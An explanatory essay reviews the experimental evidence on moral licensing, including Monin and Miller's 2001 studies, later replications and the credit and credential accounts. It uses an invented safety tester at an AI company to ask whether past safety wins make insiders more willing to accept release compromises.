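# Moral licensing: do past good deeds make people accept later compromises?

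## What moral licensing is and why it is applied to insiders

Moral licensing is the hypothesis that a good deed leaves a person freer to do something questionable afterwards. Social psychologists have tested it since 2001, mostly in short experiments on hiring choices, charitable giving, cheating and shopping. It might also help explain why some people who stay in an organisation they have doubts about, hoping to improve it from within, end up accepting things they once opposed. Safety-minded staff at AI companies are among the people it might apply to.

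Ruth, an invented example, runs safety tests at an AI company. She worries about how fast the company releases new models, but she stays because she thinks she can do more inside than outside, which makes her an insider in the sense used here. In March she argues that a new model needs more testing and wins a month's delay. When the next model is due in October, one of the tests she insisted on in March is not ready, and the company has already announced the launch date. Her manager asks her to agree to a release without that test, and she does.

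Here the delay counts as a safety win and the October agreement as a concession, since it falls short of what Ruth would earlier have demanded. The licensing claim is that the win helped to cause the concession. It implies that, all else being equal, Ruth is more likely to agree in October if she won a delay in March than if she spent March on routine work.

Ruth's conduct could easily have other causes. The March tests may have turned up nothing, in which case it makes sense for her to care less about one of them in October. The October model may be a minor update. She may be saving her influence for a fight that matters more to her, or she may have won the delay by promising to be flexible later. She may be exhausted, afraid for her job, or persuaded of her colleagues' view after a few years of spending time with them. If she made that promise, the March win did lead to the October concession,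 but through bargaining rather than a change in her conscience. An observer who saw only the win and then the concession could not tell any of these explanations apart from licensing.

### Licensing, consistency, credits and credentials

*Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010), a review whose definition later researchers often use, describes licensing as past good deeds freeing people to do things they would otherwise avoid "for fear of feeling or appearing immoral". A licence removes that fear when the wish or pressure to do something questionable is already there. Ruth had a launch date and a manager pushing her to say yes. If licensing was at work, what she did in March removed her worry that saying yes would make her someone who lets things slide.

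*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) gives the more everyday example of someone who volunteers at the local community centre and later finds it more acceptable to "forget" some income on a tax return. The lapse can also be milder. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms of licensing: doing more of something bad, such as cheating, and doing less of something good, such as giving to charity.

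In both forms, the person behaves less well than a comparable person without the good deed, but may still behave quite decently or even be right. Merritt and colleagues suggest that a licence may sometimes help people make hard but necessary trade-offs. Their example is a medical team that can treat only one of two equally sick patients and might otherwise freeze. So proof that licensing influenced Ruth would not settle whether the October release was a mistake.

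Moral consistency is the opposite pattern, in which a good deed leads to more good behaviour. Its literature is older and larger, and much of it concerns the "foot-in-the-door" technique, where agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a bigger one. In a 1979 experiment by Foss and Dempsey, which Ferguson and colleagues cite, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The usual explanation is that people learn what they are like partly by watching what they do. On this account, Ruth would refuse in October because March taught her to see herself as someone who holds releases until the tests are done.

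Both stories sound plausible, but that is little reason to believe either, because somebody could use what happened in March to explain whatever Ruth does in October. Researchers have tried to predict which pattern will occur. Mullen and Monin, in their review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), conclude that consistency is more likely when people think abstractly about how the deed connects to their values, and licensing when they think concretely about what they have done. On that view, much would depend on whether Ruth remembers her win as "I care about testing" or as "I got them a month".

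Psychologists have two main explanations for why licensing would happen. One is moral credit, which works like a bank balance. Good deeds add to it, and a later bad act, which the person still sees as bad, draws it down. If Ruth has moral credit, she knows that the test ought to be there, but feels that what she did in March entitles her to overlook one omission.

A moral credential is a good record that people treat as evidence about what a later, doubtful act means, so the act no longer seems bad at all. The term comes from the first licensing experiments, which Monin and Miller (2001) reported in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*. With a credential, Ruth reasons that someone who fought for a month of testing is plainly not careless about safety, so her agreement in October must be a sound judgement about an unimportant test. Merritt and colleagues think both processes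 are real and can operate together.

### The two-step experiment

Nobody can observe what Ruth would have done if she had spent March on routine work, so experimenters compare groups of people instead. Nearly all of the laboratory evidence comes from one basic design.

In the first step, experimenters randomly assign some participants to do, recall or imagine a good deed. The rest, the control group, do a neutral task, read or think about someone else's behaviour, or do nothing. In the second step, everyone faces the same choice, such as how much money to give away or whether to cheat for a larger payment. Participants usually don't learn that the two steps are connected, and some experimenters present them as unrelated studies by different research teams. The result is called licensing if the good-deed group behaves worse on average than the control group, and consistency if it behaves better.

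The random assignment matters because people who do good deeds by choice differ from people who do not. Staff who win delays at an AI company are probably more senior or more persuasive than those who ask and fail, and either trait could affect how they handle the next release. Random assignment balances such traits across the groups, apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute a gap in the second step to the deed. Ferguson and colleagues therefore excluded from their review any study that grouped people by what they had already chosen to do. They also excluded studies that measured the second step in a later session, because participants could do other good or bad things in between.

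The neutral group is just as important, though some researchers have left it out and compared people who recalled a good deed with people who recalled a bad one. People who have just thought about their own bad behaviour may try to make up for it, which psychologists call moral cleansing or moral compensation. So if the good-deed group gives less than the bad-deed group, the comparison cannot show whether the good deed lowered giving or the bad deed raised it.

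Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, asked 940 Americans online to write a short story about themselves using nine words, which described good traits, described bad traits or were neutral, depending on the group. The participants then said how much of a possible $10 bonus they would donate. The bad-trait group offered more than both other groups, but the good-trait group did not differ reliably from the neutral group, so if there was any effect, it was people making amends. A study without the neutral group could have reported the gap between the good-trait and bad-trait groups as licensing.

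The same mistake is easy to make about real careers. Suppose that in the spring Ruth's colleague Tom approved a release that went badly, and he has been strict about everything since. Ruth looks lax in October compared with Tom, even if what happened in March had no effect on her.

It is less clear how much damage the wrong comparison has done to the literature as a whole. In their 2015 review, Blanken and colleagues pooled studies with either kind of comparison group and found no evidence that the choice of group changed the size of the effect. Ferguson and colleagues were stricter and excluded every study whose only comparison group was a bad-deed group.

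### Reading an effect size

Experiments measure results in different units, such as dollars or points on a hiring scale, so researchers convert them to a common measure called an effect size. One such measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores. If the control group gives $5.00 on average, the good-deed group gives $4.38, and the standard deviation is $2.00, then d is $0.62 divided by $2.00, or 0.31. Many papers instead report Hedges' g, which applies a small correction because d comes out slightly too large in small samples, as Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. For most purposes, d and g can be interpreted the same way. Positive values mean licensing and negative values mean consistency, the convention Ferguson and colleagues use.

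A d of 0.31 does not mean much to most people on its own. A more intuitive version, which Lakens also recommends, is the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other. The formula, as given in Pearson's *Cohen's d Effect Size Calculator*, is Φ(d/√2), where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. (The √2 is there because the gap between two random people varies more than either person's score does.)

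In 2015, Blanken and colleagues calculated an average effect of d = 0.31 from 91 studies. With an effect of that size, a random person from the licensed group behaves worse than a random control about 59% of the time. Ferguson and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.15 when many laboratories together repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments, which lowers the figure to about 54%. With no effect (d = 0), it would be 50%.

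A figure of 59% does not mean that 59% of people took a licence, because the same average could come from a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few. The conversion to percentages is exact only when both sets of scores follow bell curves with equal spread. *Not normal* (Perugini, Calignano and Pastore, 2026) reports simulations showing that it can be quite inaccurate when they do not. Charitable donations typically break these conditions, since many people give nothing and a few give a lot. It seems safest to treat 59% and 54% as approximate.

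By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so 0.31 is between small and medium. Lakens calls these labels arbitrary and points out that a treatment that reliably reduced suicides would matter a great deal even if its effect were only 0.1. A small effect could also matter in a company if it influenced many people over many decisions, but it would be a poor basis for judging any one person. Suppose the full 0.31 carried over to AI companies, and we compared pairs of otherwise similar insiders, one with a recent safety win and one without. If we always guessed that the one with the win would be more accommodating, we would be right 59 times in 100.

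Small effects are also hard to detect. For their online study, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 918 participants to have a 95% chance of finding an effect of 0.26. A study with a few dozen people can easily miss an effect of that size or, by chance, find one several times too large. Studies with positive results are published more often, so the overestimates are more likely to appear in print. This publication bias inflates averages taken from the literature. One way to check whether a particular result was due to chance is a direct replication, which repeats an earlier study with materials and procedure as close to the original as possible.

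Opinion on licensing has shifted. In 2010 Merritt and colleagues considered it well established in a variety of domains, but by 2024 Ferguson and colleagues described failed replications and doubts about its robustness. It is still unclear whether the effect is real, and even if it is, it may not apply to insiders. Ruth's win took a month of argument with people she still works with, whereas a participant in one of these experiments may only have written a few flattering sentences about herself.

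## Monin and Miller's three experiments of 2001

The first licensing experiments were about prejudice. Monin and Miller, two psychologists at Princeton University, began with the fear many Americans have of being called racist or sexist, or of discovering that they are. That fear can change what people do, as in a 1971 study they describe. Couples arrived at smart restaurants with the man in a turtleneck and no tie, which broke the dress code, and the staff were nearly twice as likely to seat the couple if they were Black. The staff had a good reason to refuse everyone, but refusing a Black couple might have looked like racism.

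An excuse can make people less afraid of looking prejudiced. In a 1979 study, participants chose between two screens, with a disabled or otherwise stigmatised person already sitting at one of them. If both screens showed the same film, avoiding that person had only one obvious explanation. If the films were different, participants seemed comfortable sitting elsewhere, since they might simply have preferred the other film. Monin and Miller thought a good record could also work as an excuse. A man who has just shown that he isn't sexist has less reason to worry that his next opinion will seem sexist, so they expected him to voice it more freely.

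Earlier research had mostly studied people who were given reasons to doubt that they were unprejudiced. In 1973, for example, two psychologists used fake readings of bodily arousal to raise this doubt in students who thought of themselves as unprejudiced. Those students then gave more money to a Black panhandler. Monin and Miller wanted to know what happens when people's own actions give them grounds to feel unprejudiced.

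### Study 1: rejecting sexist statements

A female experimenter approached 202 Princeton undergraduates on campus and asked them to fill in an anonymous two-page survey. Two didn't finish, which left 114 men and 86 women. For 119 of these students, the survey began with five negative statements about women, which they had to mark right or wrong. The other 81 saw no statements. One version of the statements was about "most" women ("Most women are not really smart") and the other about "some" women. Sweeping claims are easier to reject, and students with the "most" version rejected 4.15 of the five on average, against 2.49 for the "some" version. The answers of students in the "most" group therefore gave them more evidence that they were not sexist.

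Everyone then answered three filler questions about the building industry and imagined managing a small cement company in New Jersey. The company needed someone to travel between building sites and negotiate with foremen. Bargaining could be harsh, and clients would not take a person seriously who lacked confidence in their technical skills. Monin and Miller wrote the story so that a man would seem the natural choice. They asked whether the job was better suited to one gender, on a seven-point scale from "much better for women" to "much better for men". In the reported results, 4 means no preference and higher scores favour a man.

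The averages were as follows, with the number of students in brackets. (The split by sex follows from the degrees of freedom in the reported tests.)

| | Rated "most" statements | Rated "some" statements | Saw no statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5.1 (30) | 4.4 (26) | 4.6 (58) |
| Women | 4.4 (30) | 4.3 (33) | 4.4 (23) |
| Everyone | 4.8 (60) | 4.3 (59) | 4.5 (81) |

Students who had rejected the sweeping statements favoured a man more than the others did, as Monin and Miller had predicted, but the whole difference came from the male students. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, put the effect among men at d = 0.87 against the "some" group and d = 0.61 against the group that saw no statements. The smaller figure is the better measure of licensing, because students in the "some" group had just rejected only about half of a list of sexist statements, and some of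 them may have been making up for it when they judged the cement job. The two comparison groups did not differ reliably, so there is no clear sign of this, though a comparison of 26 men with 58 could easily have missed it.

Monin and Miller had not expected the women to be unaffected. They suggest that the "most" statements insulted women instead of reassuring them, and some women did complain about the items. Another possible explanation is that women do not worry about seeming sexist. To check this, Monin and Miller gave 55 other students a questionnaire. The women were no less concerned than the men about what others would think, and more concerned about meeting their own standards. The insult explanation is sensible, but Monin and Miller arrived at it after seeing the result. An effect that nobody predicted and that appears in only one part of the sample is more likely to be a fluke than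 one that appears throughout, and this one rests on 30 men. When Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 3,000 people, they found a much smaller effect and no difference between the sexes.

Reading the sexist statements might also have made the men more willing to express sexism themselves. Hearing other people express prejudice can have that effect, and the "most" statements were the more blatant ones. Monin and Miller therefore asked 39 more men to rate how ambiguous each statement was, so that they read the statements carefully but had no chance to reject them. They compared these men with the 56 who had marked the statements right or wrong, and concluded that reading alone had no effect.

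Across all 95 men, the choice between "most" and "some" made no overall difference, but its effect depended very strongly on whether the men had judged the statements or only read them. The readers must therefore have moved in the opposite direction from the judges, favouring a man less after the "most" statements than after the "some" ones. If the 39 readers were split evenly between the two versions, the gap was probably about half a point. This still counts against the idea that they absorbed the sexism. But the theory gives no reason for readers to favour a man less after the "most" statements, and a gap of that size could easily be chance in groups of about 20. The main result, a gap of 0.5 to 0.7 points, came from groups that were not much larger.

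### Study 2: hiring the star applicant

For the second study, Monin and Miller wanted to include racism and to use a good deed that would not insult anyone. In the laboratory, they asked 132 undergraduates, 50 men and 82 women, to choose one of five applicants for a starting position at a large consulting firm. Each applicant had a photograph, a name, a college, a major and a grade average. The fourth was plainly the best, with the highest grades and an economics degree from a prestigious college. For some participants this applicant was a White woman, for others a Black man, and for the control group a White man. The other four were always White men.

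After some filler questions, half of the participants got the cement job from Study 1. The other half imagined being police chief in a small rural town whose population had always been White. The chief has heard good officers tell racist jokes, and a Black patrolman left within a year because of hostile conditions. The chief regrets this and is trying to change attitudes, but doesn't want major unrest in a force that does its job well. Monin and Miller then asked whether a vacancy in the force was better suited to any one ethnicity. Participants who had been offered a female star always got the cement job and those offered a Black star the police job, so that the good deed and the later question concerned the same kind of prejudice.

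Participants whose star applicant was a woman or a Black man averaged 4.8 on the second question, against 4.4 in the control group (d ≈ 0.4). The effect did not differ reliably between the two jobs or, this time, between men and women. The lack of a sex difference fits the theory that the statements in Study 1 had insulted women, but only 66 people answered the cement question, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

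Twenty-two participants had not picked the star. Monin and Miller kept them in the main analysis because excluding people for a choice they made after random assignment can leave groups that are no longer comparable. Without them, the gap grew to 4.9 against 4.3. The gap should grow if choosing the woman or the Black man mattered, since participants who passed over that applicant had earned no credential. But it could also grow if those participants were different to begin with, so the main analysis is safer.

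Participants might also have been trying to be even-handed, giving one job to a woman and the next to a man. Monin and Miller reply that the control group chose a man for the consulting job and did not then favour a woman for the cement job. But the control group had only five White men to choose from, and people who pick a man from a list without women have little reason to feel they owe the next job to a woman. Their stronger argument is that nobody in Study 1 had given a woman anything, so there was no earlier favour to balance.

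### Study 3: a second experimenter

The first two studies could not show whether the credentials eased participants' worries about what they themselves were like or about what the experimenter would think of them. The answers were confidential, but the same experimenter had access to both, so a participant could have hoped that the experimenter would excuse the second answer because of the first.

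Monin and Miller tested this with 35 students but excluded four who had taken part in an earlier version and one who was suspicious, leaving 30. All of them chose a consultant and then answered the police question. Two groups gave both answers to the same experimenter. The star applicant was Black for one of these groups and White for the other, which was the control. The third group also had a Black star applicant, but after they made their choice, a second experimenter came in and asked whether there was time for his own questionnaire. The first experimenter let him hand out the police question. As far as these participants knew, he would never learn whom they had picked.

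The third group averaged 4.8, almost the same as the 4.9 in the group with one experimenter, while the control group averaged 4.2. If credentials worked only by improving a person's image in front of an audience, they should have had no effect in the third group. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by affecting how people see themselves.

This claim matters to anyone interested in conscience, but it rests on very few people. The reported tests imply that 21 participants were in the two groups with one experimenter, which leaves nine who met the second experimenter. Monin and Miller never compared those nine directly with the control group. They first combined the two groups with a Black star and found that they differed from the control group. They then compared the Black-star group that had one experimenter with the other two groups and found no reliable difference.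 But the first result depends heavily on the Black-star group with one experimenter, where nobody doubted that credentials could work, and the second is a failure to find a difference among 30 people. Judging from the rounded averages, a direct comparison of the nine with the control group would have come out close to the usual threshold for significance, on one side or the other. Study 3's clever staging suits the question, but the study needed many more participants. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, has since reopened the matter by examining whether licensing depends on being watched.

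### A fear removed

In Monin and Miller's account, a participant faced with the cement job is inclined to say that a man would suit it better, but is reluctant to say so because it might be sexist. Credentials reduce the reluctance without changing the inclination. Monin and Miller do not think that picking a Black consultant made anyone more prejudiced, and they describe the participants with credentials as responding more honestly.

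The averages fit this account reasonably well. Even the control groups slightly favored the man or the White officer, with averages from 4.2 to 4.6, so there was some preference for credentials to release. Giurge, Lin and Effron, who later used the cement question, likewise say in *Moral Credentials and the 2020 Democratic Presidential Primary* that it measures willingness to express a view in public and was never meant to reveal private attitudes about gender. But Monin and Miller did not measure how worried participants were about being or seeming prejudiced, or what participants privately thought before the good deed. The fear and its removal are inferences from a difference in the final answers.

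Monin and Miller may have had further evidence. Xiao, Li and colleagues later repeated Study 2 with 932 people and found no consistent effect (*Licensing via Credentials*, 2024). While preparing that study, they obtained the original materials, which included a question about whether women, or Black people, are just as able as others to do any kind of job. Xiao and colleagues note in *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #185*, an exchange with the scientists who reviewed their plans, that the 2001 paper does not report the answers. Those answers might have helped to show whether credentials changed only what participants would say about one job, or also their stated views of women and Black people in general.

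Monin and Miller argue that both bigots and people of goodwill can use credentials, but for different purposes. A prejudiced person who hires a Black applicant only because society expects it can use the hire as an excuse to say what he already wanted to say. Someone without much prejudice may use it to stop agonising over whether every remark will sound wrong. To test whether motives mattered, Monin and Miller gave the police version of Study 2 to another 191 participants, who had filled in questionnaires earlier in the semester about why they tried to avoid prejudice. Some cared mainly about their own values and others mainly about disapproval. Credentials again had a clear effect, which did not depend on either motive.

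This test of the hiring design had 191 participants, more than Study 2 itself, and in some ways it is the best evidence in the paper. But Monin and Miller describe it in one paragraph of their discussion and do not give the averages. Giurge and colleagues also consider it too small to settle whether motives matter. That seems right, because detecting a difference between two effects takes far more people than detecting one effect.

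Monin and Miller also had to explain why people behave consistently in the foot-in-the-door studies but not in theirs. They proposed that it depends on which act affects how the other is interpreted. Someone who does a friend a small favour and then refuses a big one risks looking like a fair-weather friend, which would make the small favour seem insincere, so they agree to the big one. In the hiring studies, the first act affects how the second is interpreted. After choosing a Black consultant, a participant can say that a White officer would fit in better and see this as a practical judgement about a hostile police force.

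That only works if the second act is ambiguous. Monin and Miller expect that the good deed might have made participants *more* careful if the later question had been plainly about prejudice. None of their experiments varied how blatant the second act was, so this part of the theory was a prediction when they published it.

### The best candidate

Choosing the star applicant was a very small good deed, because she had the best grades and degree, and anyone who wanted the firm to do well would have picked her. Monin and Miller accept that the choice is almost no evidence of a person's attitude to women, yet participants behaved as if it had proved they weren't prejudiced against them. They write that people treated "a molehill's worth of goodwill" as a mountain of virtue. They compare this to tokenism, where an organisation points to the few minority staff it has hired as evidence that it treats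 everyone equally.

Ethan Meyers, a reviewer of Xiao and colleagues' plans, thinks this is a reason not to accept Study 2 as evidence of anything. He understands licensing to require a moral act followed by an immoral one, and he finds neither in the study. In his view, hiring the best applicant, who happens to be Black, is not a stand against racism. Thinking that one group might, on average, suit a particular job better is not necessarily prejudiced either, since a person can believe that and still judge each applicant fairly.

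Xiao and colleagues answer that the first act only has to be something participants can look back on, when they reach the awkward question, as a sign that they are not racist, even if it was not noble. The second act only has to be something that could look racist. This is a fair defence of the credential theory, which is about how people interpret doubtful acts. Štěpán Bahník, another reviewer, suggests in *Reply to PCIRR Stage 2 decision letter #726* that students twenty years earlier may have felt they were choosing the star despite her sex or his race, which would have made the choice feel more like a credential than it does now.

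Meyers's objection still applies to any broader use of the result. A participant who says that a White officer would do better in that police force may be prejudiced, or may be trying to spare a Black recruit a miserable year. The averages cannot separate these motives, so Study 2 shows at most that people became more willing to give an answer that might look bad, not that they behaved worse. The weaker the good deed, the more surprising any effect is, and the more the conclusion depends on the data from 132 students.

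### Small groups and small movements

The groups were small. If the true effect were d = 0.31, the average in Blanken and colleagues' review, a study the size of Study 2 would detect it a little less than half the time, and the comparison of 21 people in Study 3 would detect it about one time in ten. With 21 people, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.9, nearly three times that average, to be statistically significant. Both studies found a significant effect, so either the effect was unusually strong among Princeton students at the time or Monin and Miller had some luck.

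The ratings also moved little along the scale. All the averages lie between 4.2 and 5.1, close to the neutral point. A gap of 0.4, as in Study 2, would result if four in ten participants moved one step towards the man or the White officer and the rest did not move.

Participants may not even have moved away from neutral. Xiao and colleagues point out that the scoring treats a preference for a woman as the opposite of a preference for a man, so the average also rises if fewer people favour the woman and more say that gender makes no difference, a change few would call a moral lapse. Only about 5% of participants favoured a woman in the later repeat of Study 1, so the problem may be minor. But Monin and Miller report only averages, so readers cannot check whether it affected their results.

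Nobody in these experiments hired or rejected a real person, and the doubtful answer came a few minutes after the good deed. Study 2 resembles Ruth's situation in some respects, since she too makes a series of decisions at work on the same subject, and a release without one test can be defended on practical grounds. Unlike the students' answers, her decision in October has real consequences. The pressure to give way also comes largely from her manager and the launch date, whereas Monin and Miller's theory is about people who already lean towards the doubtful option and are afraid to say so.

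## Proposed explanations and the experiments behind them

In Monin and Miller's account, moral credentials only help when the later act can be interpreted charitably. Taking extra cash from an envelope is hard to see as anything but theft, even after a good deed. If good deeds also lead people to steal, something other than credentials must explain it. The main alternative explanation is moral credit, which is the older idea.

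### Moral credit

The psychologist Nisan proposed the moral credit model in 1990. As Ferguson and colleagues describe it, people have a level at which they feel comfortably moral. A good deed lifts them above that level, and they can then do something they know is wrong without feeling like bad people.

*Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, 2009) argues that being good requires sacrifice, so people stop once they feel moral enough. In Live Science's *Saints & Sinners Both Find Moral Balance*, Iliev says that nobody could function if they put all their time and money into good works.

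To test this, they asked 46 students to write a story, supposedly for a study of handwriting, using either flattering words ("fair", "kind") or unflattering ones ("selfish", "mean"). The students then had a chance to pledge money to charity, and those who had used the flattering words pledged one fifth as much as the others. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues later repeated the writing task online.

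That figure compares a good-deed group with a bad-deed group, so it could come entirely from people making amends. Compared with a third group, whose words were neutral, the licensing effect was d = 0.62. But each group had only 14 to 17 people, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) ran from a slight consistency effect of −0.11 to a very large licensing effect of 1.35.

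In another experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues asked some participants to write about somebody they knew. For these participants, the choice of words made no difference to donations, which suggests that the effect depends on how people see themselves rather than on having pleasant words in mind.

In their last experiment, which is closer to a company decision, participants imagined managing a factory whose industry had agreed to run pollution filters 60% of the time. The filters cost the factory money and benefited everyone else. People who had written flattering stories said they would run the filters less than the neutral group did (d = 0.59), but the confidence interval again included zero. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports these intervals, along with larger replications that found no licensing.

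Mazar and Zhong (2010), in *Do Green Products Make Us Better People?*, used real money and a more obvious kind of wrongdoing. Ninety students at the University of Toronto picked products from one of two online shops. Nine of the twelve products in the green shop were environmentally friendly, compared with three of twelve in the conventional shop. The students then did a task they believed was unrelated. On each of 90 trials, a pattern of dots flashed on a screen and they pressed a key to show which side had more. They earned 5 cents for answering "right" and half a cent for "left", whether or not the answer was correct. At the end, they paid themselves from an envelope holding $5.

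The right side had more dots on 40% of the trials. Students from the conventional shop answered "right" on 42.5% of all trials and students from the green shop on 51.4%, which earned the green shoppers an extra $0.36 on average. The green shoppers also took $0.56 more from the envelope than they had earned, compared with $0.08 for the others. These effects are fairly large (d ≈ 0.5 for the lying and 0.6 for the stealing) and are based on the 81 students who paid themselves.

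An earlier experiment in the same paper gave weaker evidence. In it, 156 students either shopped in a green or conventional shop or only rated its products, and each then divided $6 with a stranger. The green shoppers gave $1.76 and the conventional shoppers $2.18, a gap that chance would produce about one time in five. Among students who only rated products, those who saw the green shop gave more ($2.12 against $1.59), but that gap was not significant either. The effect of the green shop did differ significantly between students who bought products and students who only rated them.

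Merritt and colleagues argue that being reminded of green products cannot explain the cheating, citing the students who only looked at green products. But the cheating experiment did not include a group that only looked. It is also unclear how much of a good deed the shopping was, since students in the green shop had few other products to choose from. Urban and others later tried to replicate the cheating result and failed.

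### The same win as credit and as credential

Mazar and Zhong write that green shopping establishes "moral credentials", but their result doesn't fit the usual definition of that term, because buying an efficient light bulb doesn't make theft look honest. Merritt and colleagues classify the result as credit and explain how the two accounts' predictions differ.

| | Moral credit | Moral credential |
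|---|---|---|
| How the person sees the later act | Wrong, but affordable | Not wrong |
| Must it be in the same domain as the good deed? | No | Yes |
| Must it be ambiguous? | No, unless it is in the same domain | Yes |
| How the person feels afterwards | Somewhat worse | No worse |
| How far the licence stretches | Until the credit runs out | To any number of acts the person can explain away |

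"Domain" here means the area of life an act belongs to, such as racial equality, honesty about money or product safety. The exception about ambiguity was added later to the credit explanation.

Suppose Ruth has moral credit from the month's delay she won in March. When her manager asks her to drop a test in October, she agrees, but she knows she shouldn't have and feels a little ashamed. If he asks again in December, she is more likely to refuse, because her credit is limited and she has already used some of it. She could also use the credit to excuse something unrelated to testing, such as claiming a private dinner on expenses.

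If Ruth's past good deed works as a credential, she sees nothing wrong with what she agrees to in October and feels fine afterwards. She may agree again in December and February, as long as there is a technical reason each time. What she did in March doesn't make the dinner seem acceptable, because the dinner is dishonest however carefully she tests models.

The difference matters to anyone worried about insiders making concessions. If good deeds earn moral credit, each concession uses some of it up, which should limit how many a person makes. A moral credential isn't used up, so it could make a long series of concessions seem acceptable, and the person making them would feel no discomfort to warn them.

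In principle, researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking people how bad the later act is, or by giving them several chances to misbehave and seeing whether the licence runs out. Merritt and colleagues proposed both tests in 2010, when no published study had used either.

### The limit set by hypocrisy

If moral credit worked like money, enough of it would license any misdeed. Ruth's win in March could license her to sign a false statement that the missing test had been run. That seems unlikely, plausibly because a champion of testing who lies about a test is a hypocrite.

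Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting people off the hook*, asked people to judge somebody else's behaviour. Participants were more willing to excuse sexual harassment by a person who had fought drug use among teenagers, but not by a person who had fought sexual harassment. When it was unclear whether the behaviour was harassment, either kind of good deed made participants more lenient.

Merritt and colleagues describe a version in which an executive promotes five White employees and passes over two Black ones. In the ambiguous case, he says he went by competence, and in the blatant case, he suggests African Americans make poor managers. When he had a record of fighting to recruit minorities, participants condemned him less in the ambiguous case, but not in the blatant one, where they thought him a hypocrite.

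Effron and Monin also asked participants how they interpreted the behaviour. When an ambiguous act was in the same domain as the good deed, participants who knew about the deed were less inclined to see the act as wrong, and this accounted for their leniency. When the act was in a different domain, they were lenient even though they still thought it was wrong. The first pattern fits the idea of moral credentials and the second fits moral credit, so this is some of the better evidence that both exist. It isn't conclusive, because people who already feel forgiving may describe an act more kindly to justify their leniency.

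All of this concerns licences that people grant to others. There is little evidence on whether people apply the same limits to themselves. Ferguson and colleagues found only one experiment that varied how ambiguous the participants' own misbehaviour was, and none that varied both ambiguity and domain. The claim that hypocrisy limits self-licensing is therefore mostly extrapolated from how people judge executives in short fictional scenarios.

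The licence people give themselves could easily differ from the licence onlookers give them. Merritt and colleagues suggest that people may see their own conduct as ambiguous when onlookers see a plain violation. Onlookers also differ from one another. In a 2009 study by Czopp, a White man made a potentially offensive claim about African Americans, with or without first saying "I'm not racist or anything, but". White participants thought him marginally less racist when he said it, and Black participants thought him significantly more racist. An earlier study by Krumm and Corning found that heterosexual participants gave people credit for things like attending a gay rights parade, while gay participants gave them less. By analogy, Ruth's colleagues might forgive her October decision more readily than the people whom an untested model could harm. We could not tell from their reactions whether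 Ruth had forgiven herself, or whether she thought she had done anything wrong.

### Bad deeds avoided, good deeds planned

A safety win is often something bad that did not happen. In March, for example, Ruth's company could have released the model at once but didn't. Effron, Miller and Monin (2012), in *Inventing racist roads not taken*, tested whether people take credit for not committing misdeeds when they had the chance.

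In six experiments with White participants, those who could point to a racist alternative to what they had done felt that they had more evidence of their own virtue, and went on to express less racial sensitivity. They were also more likely to favour White people over Black people when answering questions about employment and dividing money. In *The immoral road not taken* (Effron, 2011), a doctoral thesis on the same subject, the hiring effect appeared only among participants with relatively prejudiced racial attitudes. That fits Monin and Miller's view that a licence releases an inclination a person already has.

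In the other three experiments, the researchers made participants feel less secure about being non-racist. Participants then remembered an earlier task as having offered more chances to act in a racist way. They overestimated how many Black people they had come across in it, or remembered particular individuals as looking more stereotypically Black. In *The unhealthy road not taken*, Effron, Monin and Miller (2013) similarly found that dieters who thought about unhealthy things they could have eaten had weaker intentions to keep losing weight.

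If this carries over to insiders, a proposal nobody adopted could ease Ruth's conscience as much as a win would. She might agree to drop one test and feel virtuous because someone had suggested dropping four. If she feels uneasy about agreeing, she may later remember the suggestion as worse than it was.

Planning a good deed may also have a licensing effect. Cascio and Plant (2015), in *Prospective moral licensing*, report four studies in which people who expected to do something good, such as giving blood or taking part in a fundraiser, showed more racial bias than controls. Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today* describes one of them, with 94 students, none of them Black. The researchers asked some of the students whether they would give blood if there were a blood drive in the next few weeks, and 25 said yes. Another 29 answered a question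 with no moral content, and 27 answered no question. The students then rated statements such as "Generally, blacks are not as smart as whites". The 25 who had said they would give blood expressed significantly more prejudice than either of the other groups.

Cascio and Plant see this as evidence for credit, because agreeing with such a statement is blatantly prejudiced and offering to give blood cannot make it seem less so. The reasoning is sound if the effect is real. But the three groups add up to 81, and the 13 missing students are presumably those who refused to give blood. If so, the study compared people who chose to do good with people who never had the choice, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. Willing blood donors might be less prejudiced than average, which would make the finding more impressive, but that is a guess.

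Other experiments on good intentions avoid this problem. Merritt and colleagues describe one by Khan and Dhar in which people picked a free film from a list of lowbrow and highbrow titles. They were more likely to choose a lowbrow film if they expected to choose again the following week, presumably because they meant to pick a highbrow one, such as *Schindler's List*, then. In another, by Tanner and Carlson, people first estimated how likely they would be to give blood in an ideal world. They then gave much lower estimates for the real world than people who were asked only about the real world.

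This may be the variant that insiders should worry about most, because it is easy to think "I'll insist on it next time." Ruth could excuse a compromise this way even if she had won nothing in March.

### Borrowed and prearranged licences

People may also feel licensed by their group's good deeds. In *Vicarious Moral Licensing* (2011), Kouchaki reported five studies in which people were more willing to express prejudiced attitudes when members of their group had already shown they were unprejudiced. Meijers (2018) found evidence of the same effect for environmentally friendly behaviour. The studies did not show the reverse, in which people make up for others' failings.

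If a company has a respected safety team, everyone on that team could draw moral license from its reputation. This would also make licensing harder to detect. If Ruth's colleagues also feel licensed by her March win, comparing her with a colleague who did routine work that month would show little difference, even if the win had loosened the whole team's standards.

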